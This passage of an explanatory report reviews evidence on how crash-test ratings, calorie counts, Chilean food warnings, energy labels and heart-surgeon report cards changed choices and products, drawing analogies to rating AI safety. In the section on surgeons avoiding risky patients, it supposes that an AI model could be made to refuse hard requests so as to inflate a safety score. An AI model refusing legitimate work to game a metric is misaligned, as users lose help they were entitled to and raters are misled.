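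In *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety*, Sheehan-Connor (2022) used the timing of redesigns to estimate that IIHS's tests prevent 1,650 deaths a year. He found that buyers had moved towards highly rated cars and that carmakers had built safer ones. IIHS's own estimate, published in 2026, is nearly 50,000 lives saved since 1995, or roughly 1,600 a year. IIHS attributes 18,224 of these to the side test and 1,432 to the roof test, which it ended in 2022 after the government adopted similar requirements for every car.

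## Do calorie counts and warning labels change what food people buy?

Calorie counts on menus have a very small effect on what people order, about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Warning labels on food packets in Chile seem to have had a much larger effect. Sales of breakfast cereals with a warning fell by about a quarter compared with sales of cereals without one. Much of this difference comes from how the two effects were measured, so it doesn't prove that warnings work better than calorie counts. The Chilean data are more useful for working out when a label changes sales, because the same warning had a large effect on some foods and almost none on others.

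### Calorie counts in New York

In 2008 New York City began requiring large restaurant chains to post calories on their menus. *Calorie Labeling And Food Choices* (Elbel, Kersh and colleagues, 2009) reports on receipts and survey answers collected from 1,156 adults at fast-food restaurants in low-income parts of the city, with Newark, New Jersey, which had no such rule, as a comparison. The study detected no change in the calories people bought, although 27.7% of the New Yorkers who saw the counts said the information had influenced them.

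The receipts do not prove that these customers were wrong about their own choices. Marketplace (2009) reports that about half of customers noticed the counts, and that nine in ten of those who felt influenced said they had chosen something healthier. The customers who said this made up only about one in eight of the total. If each of them had cut 100 calories, the average would have fallen by about 12, probably too little for a study of this size to detect. *Influence of Calorie Labeling on Food Choice*, a conference abstract, also reports that the second round of receipts came only about a month after the counts appeared.

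*Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2010) covered enough Starbucks transactions to detect a small change. It found that calories per transaction fell by 6% and that customers chose different food but hardly changed their drinks. NBER's summary of the study, which has the same title, gives the averages as 247 calories before posting and 232 after, with Starbucks shops in Boston and Philadelphia, which did not post calories, as the comparison. Elbel's team could easily have missed a fall of 15 calories, so the two results are compatible.

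A larger receipt study, described in the medical research digest NEJM Clinician, covered more than 15,000 lunchtime customers at New York's top 11 fast-food chains. The average purchase was 828 calories in 2007 and 846 in 2009, but the average fell significantly at three chains, including McDonald's (from 829 to 786). Without a comparison city, it is hard to tell whether the calorie counts caused those falls or the chains had changed their menus.

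The best overall estimate comes from *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. Labels reduced the calories people selected by 0.06 standard deviations. The standard deviation for a typical meal is about 185 calories, so the reduction is about 11 calories, or 1.8% of a 600-calorie meal. The margin of error runs from 6 to 15 calories, so the effect is small but probably real. The review also estimates that labels reduced the calories people ate by 35 per meal, but Clarke and colleagues have little confidence in that figure because most of those studies were short and took place in laboratories.

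### England's 2022 law

Since April 2022, restaurants, cafes and takeaways in England with at least 250 employees have had to show calories where customers choose their food. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, surveyed 6,578 customers before and after the change. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they estimated that customers bought 11 calories more after the law took effect, with a margin of error from 27 fewer to 50 more. Meals averaged about 1,000 calories before the law, so Cochrane's 1.8% reduction would be about 18 calories. The English data are consistent with a reduction of that size and with no effect. The survey had no comparison group, and its first round came shortly after Covid restrictions ended.

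Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling*, added a comparison group, but their estimate is even less precise. They used purchase records from about 7,500 people and compared England with independent outlets in Scotland and Wales, because many large chains had put calories on their menus across Britain. They estimated that calories bought fell by 96 per person per week, with a margin of error from a fall of 471 to a rise of 280. Before the law, people in England bought about 922 calories a week from large chains. A 1.8% cut in those would be 17 calories, far too few for this study to detect.

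Polden and colleagues also found that the share of customers who noticed calorie information rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, but only 22% of those who noticed it, or about 6% of all customers, used it. Some of the rise in noticing may have had causes other than the labelling law. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy in out-of-home food* compared England with places that had no such law and found that noticing rose by only 4.8 percentage points more in England.

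Customers did learn from the calorie counts. They underestimated the calories in their purchase by an average of 247 before the law and by less afterwards. But a customer who learns that every dish has more calories than expected has no new reason to choose one dish over another.

*Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) found that the average restaurant menu item had 9 fewer calories (2%) five months after the law took effect than a year earlier. The items that restaurants dropped averaged 458 calories and the new ones 434, while the calories in dishes that stayed on the menu hardly changed. This study had no comparison group either, and it counted every item equally, regardless of how often people ordered it.

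### Chile's warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required makers of packaged food to print a black "high in" octagon on the front of the packet for each of four nutritional limits the food exceeds. The government announced three sets of limits in advance, each at least as strict as the last.

| Limit per 100 g of solid food | June 2016 | June 2018 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 | 300 | 275 |
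| Sugar | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |

Drinks have lower limits, but the limits don't vary by type of food, so cereals and biscuits have the same ones. Foods with no added sugar, salt or saturated fat are exempt, so plain oats carry no warning even though they exceed the calorie limit.

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the first stage using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile between May 2015 and March 2018. They concentrated on breakfast cereals, because 55 of the 94 products got a warning and 39 did not. In simplified form, they estimated

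log(quantity sold) = b × warning + c × log(price) + effects of product, shop and period + chance,

where warning is 1 for a labelled cereal after the law and 0 otherwise. The two groups of cereals had followed similar trends before the law. Afterwards, sales of labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones, and the gap lasted until the data ended.

This figure is the difference between the change in purchases of labelled cereals and the change in purchases of unlabelled ones. Customers who put back a labelled cereal usually pick up an unlabelled one, so a fall of about 13% for labelled cereals and a rise of about 13% for unlabelled ones would produce this figure.

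The law also banned advertising labelled products to children under 14, which could have reduced sales even if nobody read the labels. Barahona and colleagues report that their main results hold up when they allow for advertising. They also cite a study by Araya and others of the period before the law took effect, when labelled packets reached different shops at different times. Demand for labelled cereals fell when the packets arrived, but demand for labelled chocolates and cookies did not.

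### Correcting what shoppers believed

To test whether the warnings gave shoppers new information, Barahona and colleagues had to measure what people believed without them. By 2019 Chileans had seen the octagons for three years, so the researchers surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time. People's guesses about the sugar in each cereal were fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.76 with the true amounts, but for calories the correlation was only 0.26. This is probably because people can taste sweetness but not calories, which are closer to a credence attribute.

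The researchers then split the labelled cereals according to these beliefs. Demand for those people had thought were relatively low in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down. Those people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first, but the effect faded within six months. Nearly all of the lasting switch therefore came from shoppers who had underestimated the calories and corrected their mistake. All these cereals sat on the same shelves and carried the same style of warning, so the label's format can't explain the difference.

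A later paper, *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar pattern across types of food. Labelled soft drinks lost only about 10% of sales relative to unlabelled ones, compared with 26% for cereals. People already knew which soft drinks were sugary (the correlation was 0.94). This comparison is weaker than the one within cereals, because someone who wants a sugary drink may not accept the diet version. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Avishay-Rizi and Reshef of similar warnings in Israel, where shoppers' responses also varied between types of food.

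The warnings did not lead people to replace cereal with eggs or fruit. Cereal made up 9.9% of spending on breakfast foods both before and after the law. If shoppers don't switch between categories, labels can do little in categories where nearly every product has a warning or nearly none does, and those categories made up 59% of food spending. When every chocolate bar carries a warning octagon, the octagons give shoppers little help choosing between bars, just as Indian car buyers learned little from the ratings of five models that all had zero stars.

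If AI buyers respond the same way, a bad safety grade would reduce sales most for a product that customers had thought was safe, and less for a chatbot already known for having few safeguards.

### Recipes just under the limit

Cereal makers also changed their products to avoid the warnings. Weighted by earlier sales, the average cereal had 11.5% less sugar and 2.8% fewer calories. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, eight of them only just. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit fell below it, six of them to between 20 g and 22.5 g. Carmakers did much the same with crash-test cut-offs.

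Makers changed more products where doing so cost less. Nearly all yogurts above the sugar limit came down below it, because cheap sweeteners can replace the sugar without spoiling the taste. Only about 5% of cookies did, because sugar gives a cookie its bulk and one made without it may crumble. Makers also had less reason to change a product far above the limit, since a partial improvement would still have left it with a warning.

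Barahona, Otero and Otero used a model of the cereal market to separate the benefits of customers switching cereals from those of makers changing recipes. They measured the benefits in dollars, counting health, taste and price. If makers had changed nothing, the labels would have been worth $0.27 a year to the average customer. This fell to $0.25 when makers could change prices, and rose to $0.46 when they could also change recipes. The $0.46 figure assumes that the new recipes taste the same and that the replacement ingredients are harmless. It is only 8% of what consumers would have gained from knowing exactly what was in every cereal.

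The model also implies that the best cut-off depends on whom it is meant to influence. In a simplified version with only a sugar warning, a limit of 16.5 g per 100 g helped shoppers most if recipes stayed the same. If makers could change their recipes, the best limit was 8.5 g, because it pushed them to remove more sugar. An organisation that rates AI safety would face the same choice between a cut-off that best separates today's products and a stricter one that gives developers a target.

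After Chile's labeling law took effect, sugar per dollar spent fell by 9% and calories per dollar by 6% across all the food that Walmart's regular customers bought. Customers switching products and manufacturers changing recipes both contributed. These figures compare purchases before and after the law in a single country, so other changes in Chile may account for part of the fall.

### Is a warning better than a number?

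A warning label probably has more effect than a calorie count because it is easier to interpret. A diner who reads "540 calories" has to decide whether that is a lot, whereas an octagonal warning label means that the food is high in calories. A graded scale, like the one on appliances, requires some interpretation. Chile's legislators chose warnings because they thought the nutrition table on the back of packets was too complicated for shoppers to use.

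But the headline results measure different things: the 26.4% for warnings is a shift in sales between two groups of cereals, while the 1.8% for calorie counts is a change in the calories people chose. In the cereal model, shoppers' switching alone cut the sugar they bought by 6.8% but their calories by only 0.6%, less than Cochrane found for menus. Most cereals have similar amounts of calories, so even a large shift between them cuts few, whereas items on a menu can differ as much as a salad and a burger.

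The settings differ too. The calorie-count evidence comes mostly from American and British customers choosing a meal to eat straight away, while the Chilean evidence comes from grocery shoppers. The fairest test of the format would put warnings and calorie counts on the same products in the same shops, and none of these studies did that.

The effect of a cut-off on sellers is easier to see. English restaurants had no cut-off to meet and mostly left existing dishes unchanged, while Chilean cereal makers changed their recipes to get just within the limit. Even so, average calories fell by similar amounts, 2% on English menus and 2.8% in Chilean cereals. Chile's cut-offs most clearly reduced sugar, which makers could replace cheaply.

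## Do energy labels sell efficient appliances, and what happens when most earn the top grade?

Energy labels lead some buyers to choose efficient appliances, but not many, given that buyers save money by doing so. Even a buyer who doesn't care about the climate has a reason to read a fridge's label, because an inefficient fridge adds to the electricity bill every month. The bill covers the whole home and doesn't show how much the fridge used, but a laboratory test predicts a fridge's running cost fairly well because fridges run all day in any household. Appliances have also improved so much that too many earned the top grades, and the European Union had to reset its scale in 2021.

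### How the labels work

American appliances have carried a yellow EnergyGuide label since about 1980. It shows a model's yearly electricity use, its estimated yearly cost at the national average electricity price, and how that cost compares with those of similar models on a scale. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, points out that a refrigerator buyer still has to do things such as look up the local electricity price and add up the cost over the fridge's life.

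In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a logo with no numbers on it. Until 2004, makers could use it on a fridge that consumed at least 10% less electricity than the legal maximum. The threshold then rose to 15%, and to 20% in April 2008. The legal maximum depends on a fridge's size and features, so a large fridge with the logo can use more electricity than a small one without it.

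The European label gives each model a letter, coloured from green for the best grades to red for the worst. It also shows yearly electricity use, but not the cost.

### Who uses them

Houde studied fridge sales at a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011. When the EPA tightened the Energy Star limit in April 2008, about half of the 2,524 models on the US market lost the logo, so Houde could compare sales of the same fridge in the same shop with and without it. On average, the logo was worth about $30 to buyers with household incomes below $50,000, $57 to those with $100,000 or more, and $45 to those in between.

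These averages combine people who shop very differently. Houde used a version of the logit model from the first section to divide buyers into those who respond to local energy costs, those who respond to the logo, and those who respond to neither.

| Household income | Respond to energy costs | Respond to the logo | Respond to neither | Value of the logo to those who respond to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
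| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

Houde inferred these shares from sales rather than by asking buyers how they chose. Buyers who respond to energy costs should favour efficient models more strongly where electricity is expensive, and should not care when a fridge loses its logo. Buyers who rely on the logo should treat all certified fridges as equally efficient. The model can't separate people in the "neither" column who overlooked the information from those who understood it and didn't care.

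The figures in the last column are strikingly high, given that they exclude the value of the electricity saved. In 2008 the average certified fridge used 68 kilowatt-hours a year less than the average uncertified one, saving about $8 a year. Houde suggests that some buyers enjoy buying a green product, or assume that a certified fridge is better made in other ways. The logo may also distract people from the more accurate cost label. In a simulation that held manufacturers' behaviour fixed, buyers were a few dollars better off without Energy Star, though this counts only their private costs and benefits and excludes any pleasure they took in the logo.

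### Information against a discount

Experiments on light bulbs test this more directly, because researchers could randomly choose who got the information. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) reports two experiments on compact fluorescent bulbs, which use about a quarter of the electricity of incandescent bulbs. In the online experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans chose between the two types at a range of prices. Some then learned what each bulb costs to run, and everyone chose again. The information raised the fluorescent bulb's share at market prices by about 12 percentage points. It raised the amount people would pay for one by an average of $2.30, even though the bulb saves about $40 over its rated life.

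The effect did not appear in a trial in four large home improvement stores. Research assistants offered customers a discount for answering a short survey on a tablet. For a random half of the customers, the tablet then showed the running costs of both kinds of bulb, based on the customer's answers about wattage, number of bulbs and daily use. The assistant spent about three minutes talking through the figures. Among the 793 customers in the main analysis, who all bought a suitable type of bulb, the information raised the share choosing fluorescent by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 5.0 to a rise of 5.8. An extra 20% off fluorescent bulbs, worth about 63 cents a bulb, raised the share by roughly 10 points.

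A label is unlikely to inform a shopper better than a personal calculation that someone explains. The stores already had displays about the different bulbs, so some customers may have had little left to learn. Allcott and Taubinsky think the crowded shelves may also have made the figures harder to use. A small discount changed what many customers bought, so their choices were not fixed before they arrived. But many people dislike fluorescent bulbs for reasons that information about cost doesn't address.

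### A better number, with the same average

Participants in UK government research also found it hard to work out from an energy label how a product would affect their finances or the environment. The yellow American label does show a running cost, but the figure is wrong for many buyers. For a typical room air conditioner, the label shows the same cost in Washington state and Florida, although *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014) estimates that it costs $28 a year to run in Washington and $316 in Florida, where people use it far more.

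Davis and Metcalf asked 2,440 Americans to make three hypothetical choices, each between three air conditioners that differed only in price and running cost. Half saw the standard label, and half saw one based on electricity prices and typical use in their own state. With the local labels, people in states with high running costs picked more efficient models and people in states with low running costs picked less efficient ones, so average efficiency hardly changed. Lifetime cost (the purchase price plus running costs, with later years counting for less) fell by about $10 per air conditioner, and by $23 in the most expensive third of states.

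A study of total sales would have missed this benefit. Better information helps a buyer in Washington state see that the most efficient model isn't worth its price, so a label can work well without increasing sales of the top-graded product. Most participants could not say afterwards whether their label used national or state prices. They had accepted the printed number as given, so whoever calculates it has considerable influence over their choices.

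### Fridges built to the pass mark

Manufacturers responded to Energy Star by offering many fridges that only just qualified. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) compared the electricity use of American full-size fridges from 2003 to 2010 with the legal maximum for each type. Most models were either just within the legal maximum or just within the Energy Star limit. When the EPA announced a stricter limit, usually a year ahead, manufacturers within the same year brought out models that met it, and they dropped the old ones after it took effect. Chilean cereal makers similarly kept sugar just within the limit.

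Few fridges did much better than Energy Star required, and, as with crash-test awards, those that did earned no extra recognition. Extra efficiency costs money to build, and a buyer who looks only for the logo won't pay for it. Houde also raises the possibility that makers held back better technology so that the EPA would not tighten the requirement. Any rater that bases its next pass mark on what the top-performing sellers have already achieved gives those sellers the same reason to hold back.

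Makers also charged for the Energy Star logo, with certified fridges costing 1–6% more than similar ones without it. That premium is about what Houde estimates the average buyer would pay for the logo. The first Trump administration proposed funding Energy Star through a licence fee on makers, and Houde's simulations suggest that makers would have passed nearly all of the fee on to buyers through higher prices.

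For most of the programme's history, makers could certify their fridges by sending the EPA a list of models that met the limit. In January 2010 the EPA announced that 21 models from two brands had passed only because an incorrect test understated their electricity use. Later that year, after government investigators found the EPA's certification too lenient, the agency began requiring independent testing, though some makers could still submit lists.

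### How A+ became the worst grade

When European fridges first carried energy labels in 1995, the scale ran from A to G. Fridges improved until A no longer distinguished the best ones. The EU added A+, A++ and eventually A+++ above it instead of making an A harder to earn. It also kept tightening the minimum standard, and after 2014 shops could sell only fridges graded A+ or better. The label still showed the empty grades from A down to D, so a shopper who saw a green A+ could reasonably think the fridge was efficient even though, as The Conversation noted, it was among the worst on the market.

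In March 2021 the EU went back to a scale from A to G for fridges and several other products. It left A empty at first, and B and C nearly empty, to give makers something to aim for. It also changed how it calculated efficiency, so old grades had no simple equivalent on the new scale. A fridge that had been A+++ could become anything from B to F (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025, *How Effective are Energy Labels?*).

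The new scale was crowded too, but near the bottom. Böning, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions*, tracked about 1,100 fridge models at online shops in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. Before the change, 82% of models were rated A+ or A++. Afterward, 80% were rated E or F, and only 3% were rated C or better. The new grades separated fridges somewhat better, since the share of models with the most common grade fell from 53% to 46%. But they mainly showed buyers how far most fridges were from the top grade.

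### What buyers did with the new grades

An experiment before the change had suggested it would work well. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, asked 1,099 Germans in 2018 to imagine that their fridge had broken down and to choose between pairs of replacements. One group saw the old grades (A+++, A++ or A+), another saw the new ones (B, E or G), and a third saw both. People would pay €331 more for the best fridge than for the worst with the old grades, and €564 more with the new ones. Faure and colleagues calculated that, at typical prices, the best fridge's market share would rise from 37% to 53%.

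People who saw both the old and new grades valued the best fridge no more than those who saw only the old ones. Faure and colleagues suggest that they dismissed the new information because it seemed inconsistent with the old. Buyers could also see both grades in practice, because both labels could come in the packaging from November 2020, and some discontinued models kept their old grades until November 2021. Böning and colleagues found from archived web pages that online shops took 8–12 weeks longer than planned to put the new label on most of their fridges.

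The new scale was also more likely to influence choices in the experiment than in shops. Faure and colleagues regraded every A+++ fridge as a B. Böning's data contain 186 A+++ models, but only 34 models in total have a new grade of C or better. Most shoppers were choosing between an E and an F, not between a green B and a red G. Participants in the experiment also didn't have to pay for the fridge they chose.

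Actual sales changed less. In preliminary results from nine retailers, Böning and colleagues found that the share of purchases going to F and G models fell by about 10 percentage points after the change. Those purchases must have gone to better grades, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which. The study had no comparison group, and Covid restrictions were changing who shopped online at the time.

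Doganoglu and colleagues used a much larger set of sales records from Belgium, France, Germany and Poland. After adjusting for size and features, they found that the average fridge sold in December 2022 used 3.3–4.2% less electricity than the average one sold in March 2021. They do not credit the labels with all of this, because stricter minimum standards took effect on the same day as the new labels and electricity prices rose sharply afterwards.

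To isolate the labels' effect, they simulated giving the new grades to the fridges on sale in February 2021, the last month of the old system. Changes in buyers' choices alone would have cut the average fridge's electricity use by 0.7% in France and up to 2.2% in Germany. This is compatible with Böning's larger-sounding result, because if a tenth of buyers switch to a fridge that uses a fifth less electricity, the average falls by only 2%. Replacing every F and G fridge with an E model would have cut electricity use by 9.6–15.5% but raised prices by 6.4–9.4%.

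The new labels made buyers in three of the four countries pay slightly more attention to running costs. Belgians acted as if each euro of future electricity costs were worth 34 cents under the old grades and 47 cents under the new ones. The figure rose from 38 to 42 cents in France and from 55 to 60 in Germany, but fell from 82 to 79 in Poland. Buyers in all four countries still gave running costs less than their full weight, even though the new labels were clearer and concerned their own money.

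The simulation leaves out how manufacturers responded. When almost no fridges earn the top grade, manufacturers might be encouraged to build more efficient ones, as they were by Energy Star's limit, but the sales records end in 2022, too early to show much of this.

### Keeping a grade current

When products improve but the grading scale stays fixed, the grades eventually stop separating good products from bad ones, as also happened with crash-test grades. Adding grades at the top, as the EU did, lets existing products keep their grades but makes the least efficient products on sale look good. Resetting the scale fixes this, but for a while the same fridge can be labelled A++ on the old scale and E on the new one. A buyer who doesn't know about the reset could easily think the fridge labelled A++ is better.

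Raising a single pass mark is simpler for buyers, because a product that no longer qualifies loses its logo. But a pass mark gives them less information, and raising it works only if sellers remove the logo. Houde could not confirm that every store did so on time in 2008.

The EU expects to reset its scale roughly every ten years, so a few confusing months are tolerable. AI models are often replaced within a year. A rater that tightened its scale every few months and left old grades in circulation could keep buyers permanently in the kind of transition that cancelled the benefit in Faure's experiment. Regrading every model on the same day and withdrawing the old grades would avoid most of the problem, and is easier on a website than on stickers in thousands of shops. The rater would still have to explain that a model whose grade fell from A to C had not become less safe.

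## Did report cards on heart surgeons change where patients went?

Badly rated heart surgeons and hospitals lost some patients after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery in the early 1990s, though very few patients said they had used the ratings. The surgery uses a grafted blood vessel to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Death rates fell at the worst-rated hospitals, but some surgeons seem to have turned away sicker patients, which can improve a surgeon's rating without saving lives.

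### How the states adjusted for risk

New York began publishing death rates for hospitals in December 1990 and for surgeons soon afterwards. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Raw death rates would be unfair to hospitals that take the sickest patients, so both states used risk adjustment, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected given how ill the patients were.

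New York's hospitals report whether each bypass patient has any of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. A statistical model turns these into a chance of dying in hospital, and adding up the chances gives the hospital's expected deaths. Then

risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

Suppose two hospitals each perform 500 operations in a state with a death rate of 2.55%, about New York's average in the 1990s.

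| | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Raw death rate | Risk-adjusted death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 15 | 20 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Hospital B | 12 | 8 | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Hospital B has fewer deaths, but its patients were much healthier, so its adjusted rate is twice as high.

Hospital B might also have been unlucky. A hospital of average quality with eight expected deaths has about an 11% chance of 12 or more. Both states therefore single out only results that chance is unlikely to explain. Luck matters even more for individual surgeons, who do fewer operations. A surgeon with two expected deaths in 100 operations has a 14% chance of at least four.

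### Who lost patients

*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) compared the number of bypass operations New York hospitals did each month before and after the state first flagged them for high mortality. It covered 1991 to 1999 and adjusted for statewide changes from year to year. In the twelve months after a flag, a hospital did 4.9 fewer bypass operations a month, about a tenth of the average hospital's total. The margin of error for that decline runs from almost zero to nearly ten operations a month. Hospitals flagged for low mortality had no detectable gain.

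The flagged hospitals did 5.4 fewer operations a month on patients whose predicted risk was below the state average, and about as many as before on everyone else. Lower-risk patients usually have time to choose a hospital, while sicker ones often need surgery quickly, so this suggests that patients or their doctors were avoiding the flagged hospitals. But Cutler and colleagues could not tell whether the missing patients had surgery elsewhere or not at all.

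In Pennsylvania, a surgeon's rating seems to have affected where patients went more than the hospital's rating did. *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010) covers operations in the state between 1998 and 2006, after its report cards went online. Surgeons with a high-mortality rating did 4.76 fewer operations a quarter, and the drop lasted for years. Hospitals with the same rating had no significant drop overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have moved patients from poorly rated surgeons to other surgeons on their staff. A hospital has a reason to do this, because its own rating covers every bypass operation its surgeons perform.

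Good ratings had a weaker effect in Pennsylvania. Surgeons with low mortality gained some lower-risk patients in the first two years after a report, but not afterwards. New York's reports may have briefly shifted patients toward low-mortality hospitals and away from high-mortality ones. According to Wang and colleagues, Romano and Zhou found that low-mortality hospitals did 22% more bypass operations in the first month after a report, and high-mortality hospitals did 16% fewer in the second month.

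### Patients, doctors or insurers?

Patients are unlikely to have caused much of this shift by themselves. Schneider and Epstein (1998) surveyed 474 people who had recently had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania and found that only 12% had known about the state's guide before their operation. Fewer than 1% both knew the correct rating of their hospital or surgeon and said it had made a moderate or major difference to their choice. *How many patients really use quality report cards?* quotes the study's conclusion that publishing death rates had "virtually no direct impact" on which hospital or surgeon patients picked.

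Patients had good reason to use the ratings. A later study of 31 New York hospitals by Jha and Epstein found that patients could greatly reduce their risk of dying by choosing a top performer, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*. Jha saw no real evidence that patients did this, though the information was free.

Cardiologists, who refer patients to heart surgeons, are more likely to have caused the shift. Brown, Epstein and Schneider surveyed New York cardiologists in 2011 for *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (2013). Almost all (94%) knew about the report cards, and 25% said the ratings had moderately or substantially influenced their referrals. Most (71%) had not discussed them with any patient.

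Brown and colleagues conclude that cardiologists made little use of the ratings, but a change in referrals by a quarter of cardiologists could explain the fall in New York. If that quarter sent 40% fewer patients to flagged hospitals and the rest changed nothing, those hospitals would lose 10% of their referrals. However, the survey took place long after the period that Cutler and colleagues studied, and people do not always know what influences them.

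The evidence on insurers conflicts. Cutler and colleagues cite research suggesting that managed-care insurers, which steer members towards selected hospitals and doctors, did not use the ratings to make that selection. The Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2005) reports that ratings did influence insurers' contracts.

Insurers weren't responsible for the whole shift, though. Mukamel and colleagues studied older New Yorkers in traditional Medicare, which lets patients use any participating surgeon. They compared operations in 1991 and 1992 and found that the report cards affected which surgeons these patients used (AHRQ, *Publishing report cards about a surgeon's quality influences consumer selection of surgeons*).

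Some of the fall may have come from changes inside the hospitals rather than from lower demand. Cutler and colleagues note that surgeons at flagged hospitals may have chosen to operate less, or managers may have asked them to. If the surgeons who left had mostly done routine operations, the hospital would lose lower-risk patients even if nobody outside had read the report.

### Improving without losing customers

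New York hospitals flagged for high mortality also became safer. Their risk-adjusted death rate averaged 3.82% before the flag, and Cutler and colleagues estimate that it fell by 1.2 percentage points in the following year. Part of this fall was probably due to chance, because the earlier figure includes the bad results that led to the flag. But chance should also have pushed up death rates at hospitals flagged for low mortality, and those rose by only 0.2–0.3 points, so the high-mortality hospitals probably made some real improvement.

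Surgeons could have improved to win back profitable patients, or because they care about their patients and professional standing. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate these motives. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients had died, but they had little idea how their peers would have done with similar patients. The report cards gave this comparison to surgeons, patients and referring doctors at the same time.

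Kolstad modelled how patients chose surgeons to estimate how much business surgeons stood to gain or lose through the ratings. He then compared how much surgeons' results changed in response to this financial incentive and in response to news about their performance that was unrelated to demand. The response to the news was four times as large. If the two responses add together, about four-fifths of the improvement came from surgeons learning how they compared with their peers.

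This ratio depends on Kolstad's model of demand. If surgeons feared losing more business than the model predicted, the method would count some of that fear as professional pride. It could also count pressure from hospital managers as pride, because managers can act on a bad report before any patient leaves. Still, the result shows how a rating can improve quality even when few buyers use it, as long as sellers learn something new about themselves from it.

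Some surgeons stopped doing bypass operations. Wang and colleagues cite research that found 27 surgeons who did few operations and had high death rates had left New York's market or switched to other surgery. In Pennsylvania, the number of bypass surgeons fell from 518 to 221 between the reports for 1994 and 2003, though nearly all the decline was among surgeons who had done too few operations to be rated. Angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, was also replacing bypass surgery in those years. Epstein warned that such departures help patients only if the ratings identify the right surgeons.

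### Turning away the sickest patients

Surgeons can also lower their death rates by choosing lower-risk patients. If a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 1% chance of dying and ten who each have a 10% chance, an average of 1.9 will die. If the state's model measured every risk correctly, it would also predict 1.9 deaths, and the surgeon would gain nothing by turning away the ten riskier patients.

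But suppose these ten patients are frail in a way that the surgeon can see but the model doesn't include, so it gives each of them only a 6% chance of dying. Expected deaths then total 1.5, and the surgeon's death rate looks 27% too high. If the surgeon replaces the ten with ordinary patients, actual and expected deaths both fall to 1.0, and the surgeon looks average without having improved.

An AI developer can improve a score in the same way, by making its model decline hard requests that it might handle badly. This would raise the score if the rating counted failures only among the requests the model accepted, even if the users it turned away ended up worse off.

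In a 1995 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this harmed patients. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for older Americans who had bypass surgery or were admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on, but not who enters the heart attack group. Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the previous year, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country.

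| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The average health of heart attack patients changed by similar amounts in all states, but bypass patients became healthier on average only in the two states with report cards. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimate that the report cards reduced the average severity of bypass patients' illness by 4–5% on their measure.

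Heart attack patients in the two states became more likely to have a bypass if they had not been in hospital during the previous year. Those who had been, and so were probably sicker, became no more likely to have a bypass and less likely to have angioplasty.

These sicker patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, a large increase given the 9.4% average for all heart attack patients. More of them also had another heart attack. Deaths rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but in the other the change was small enough to be chance. Healthier patients gained little from their extra operations, and hospital spending on the average heart attack patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

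The study also found that teaching hospitals, which it assumes are better on average, began to treat a larger share of the most severely ill heart attack patients. Report cards may therefore have helped match sick patients with skilled hospitals while making surgery harder for those patients to get.

### Did the report cards save lives?

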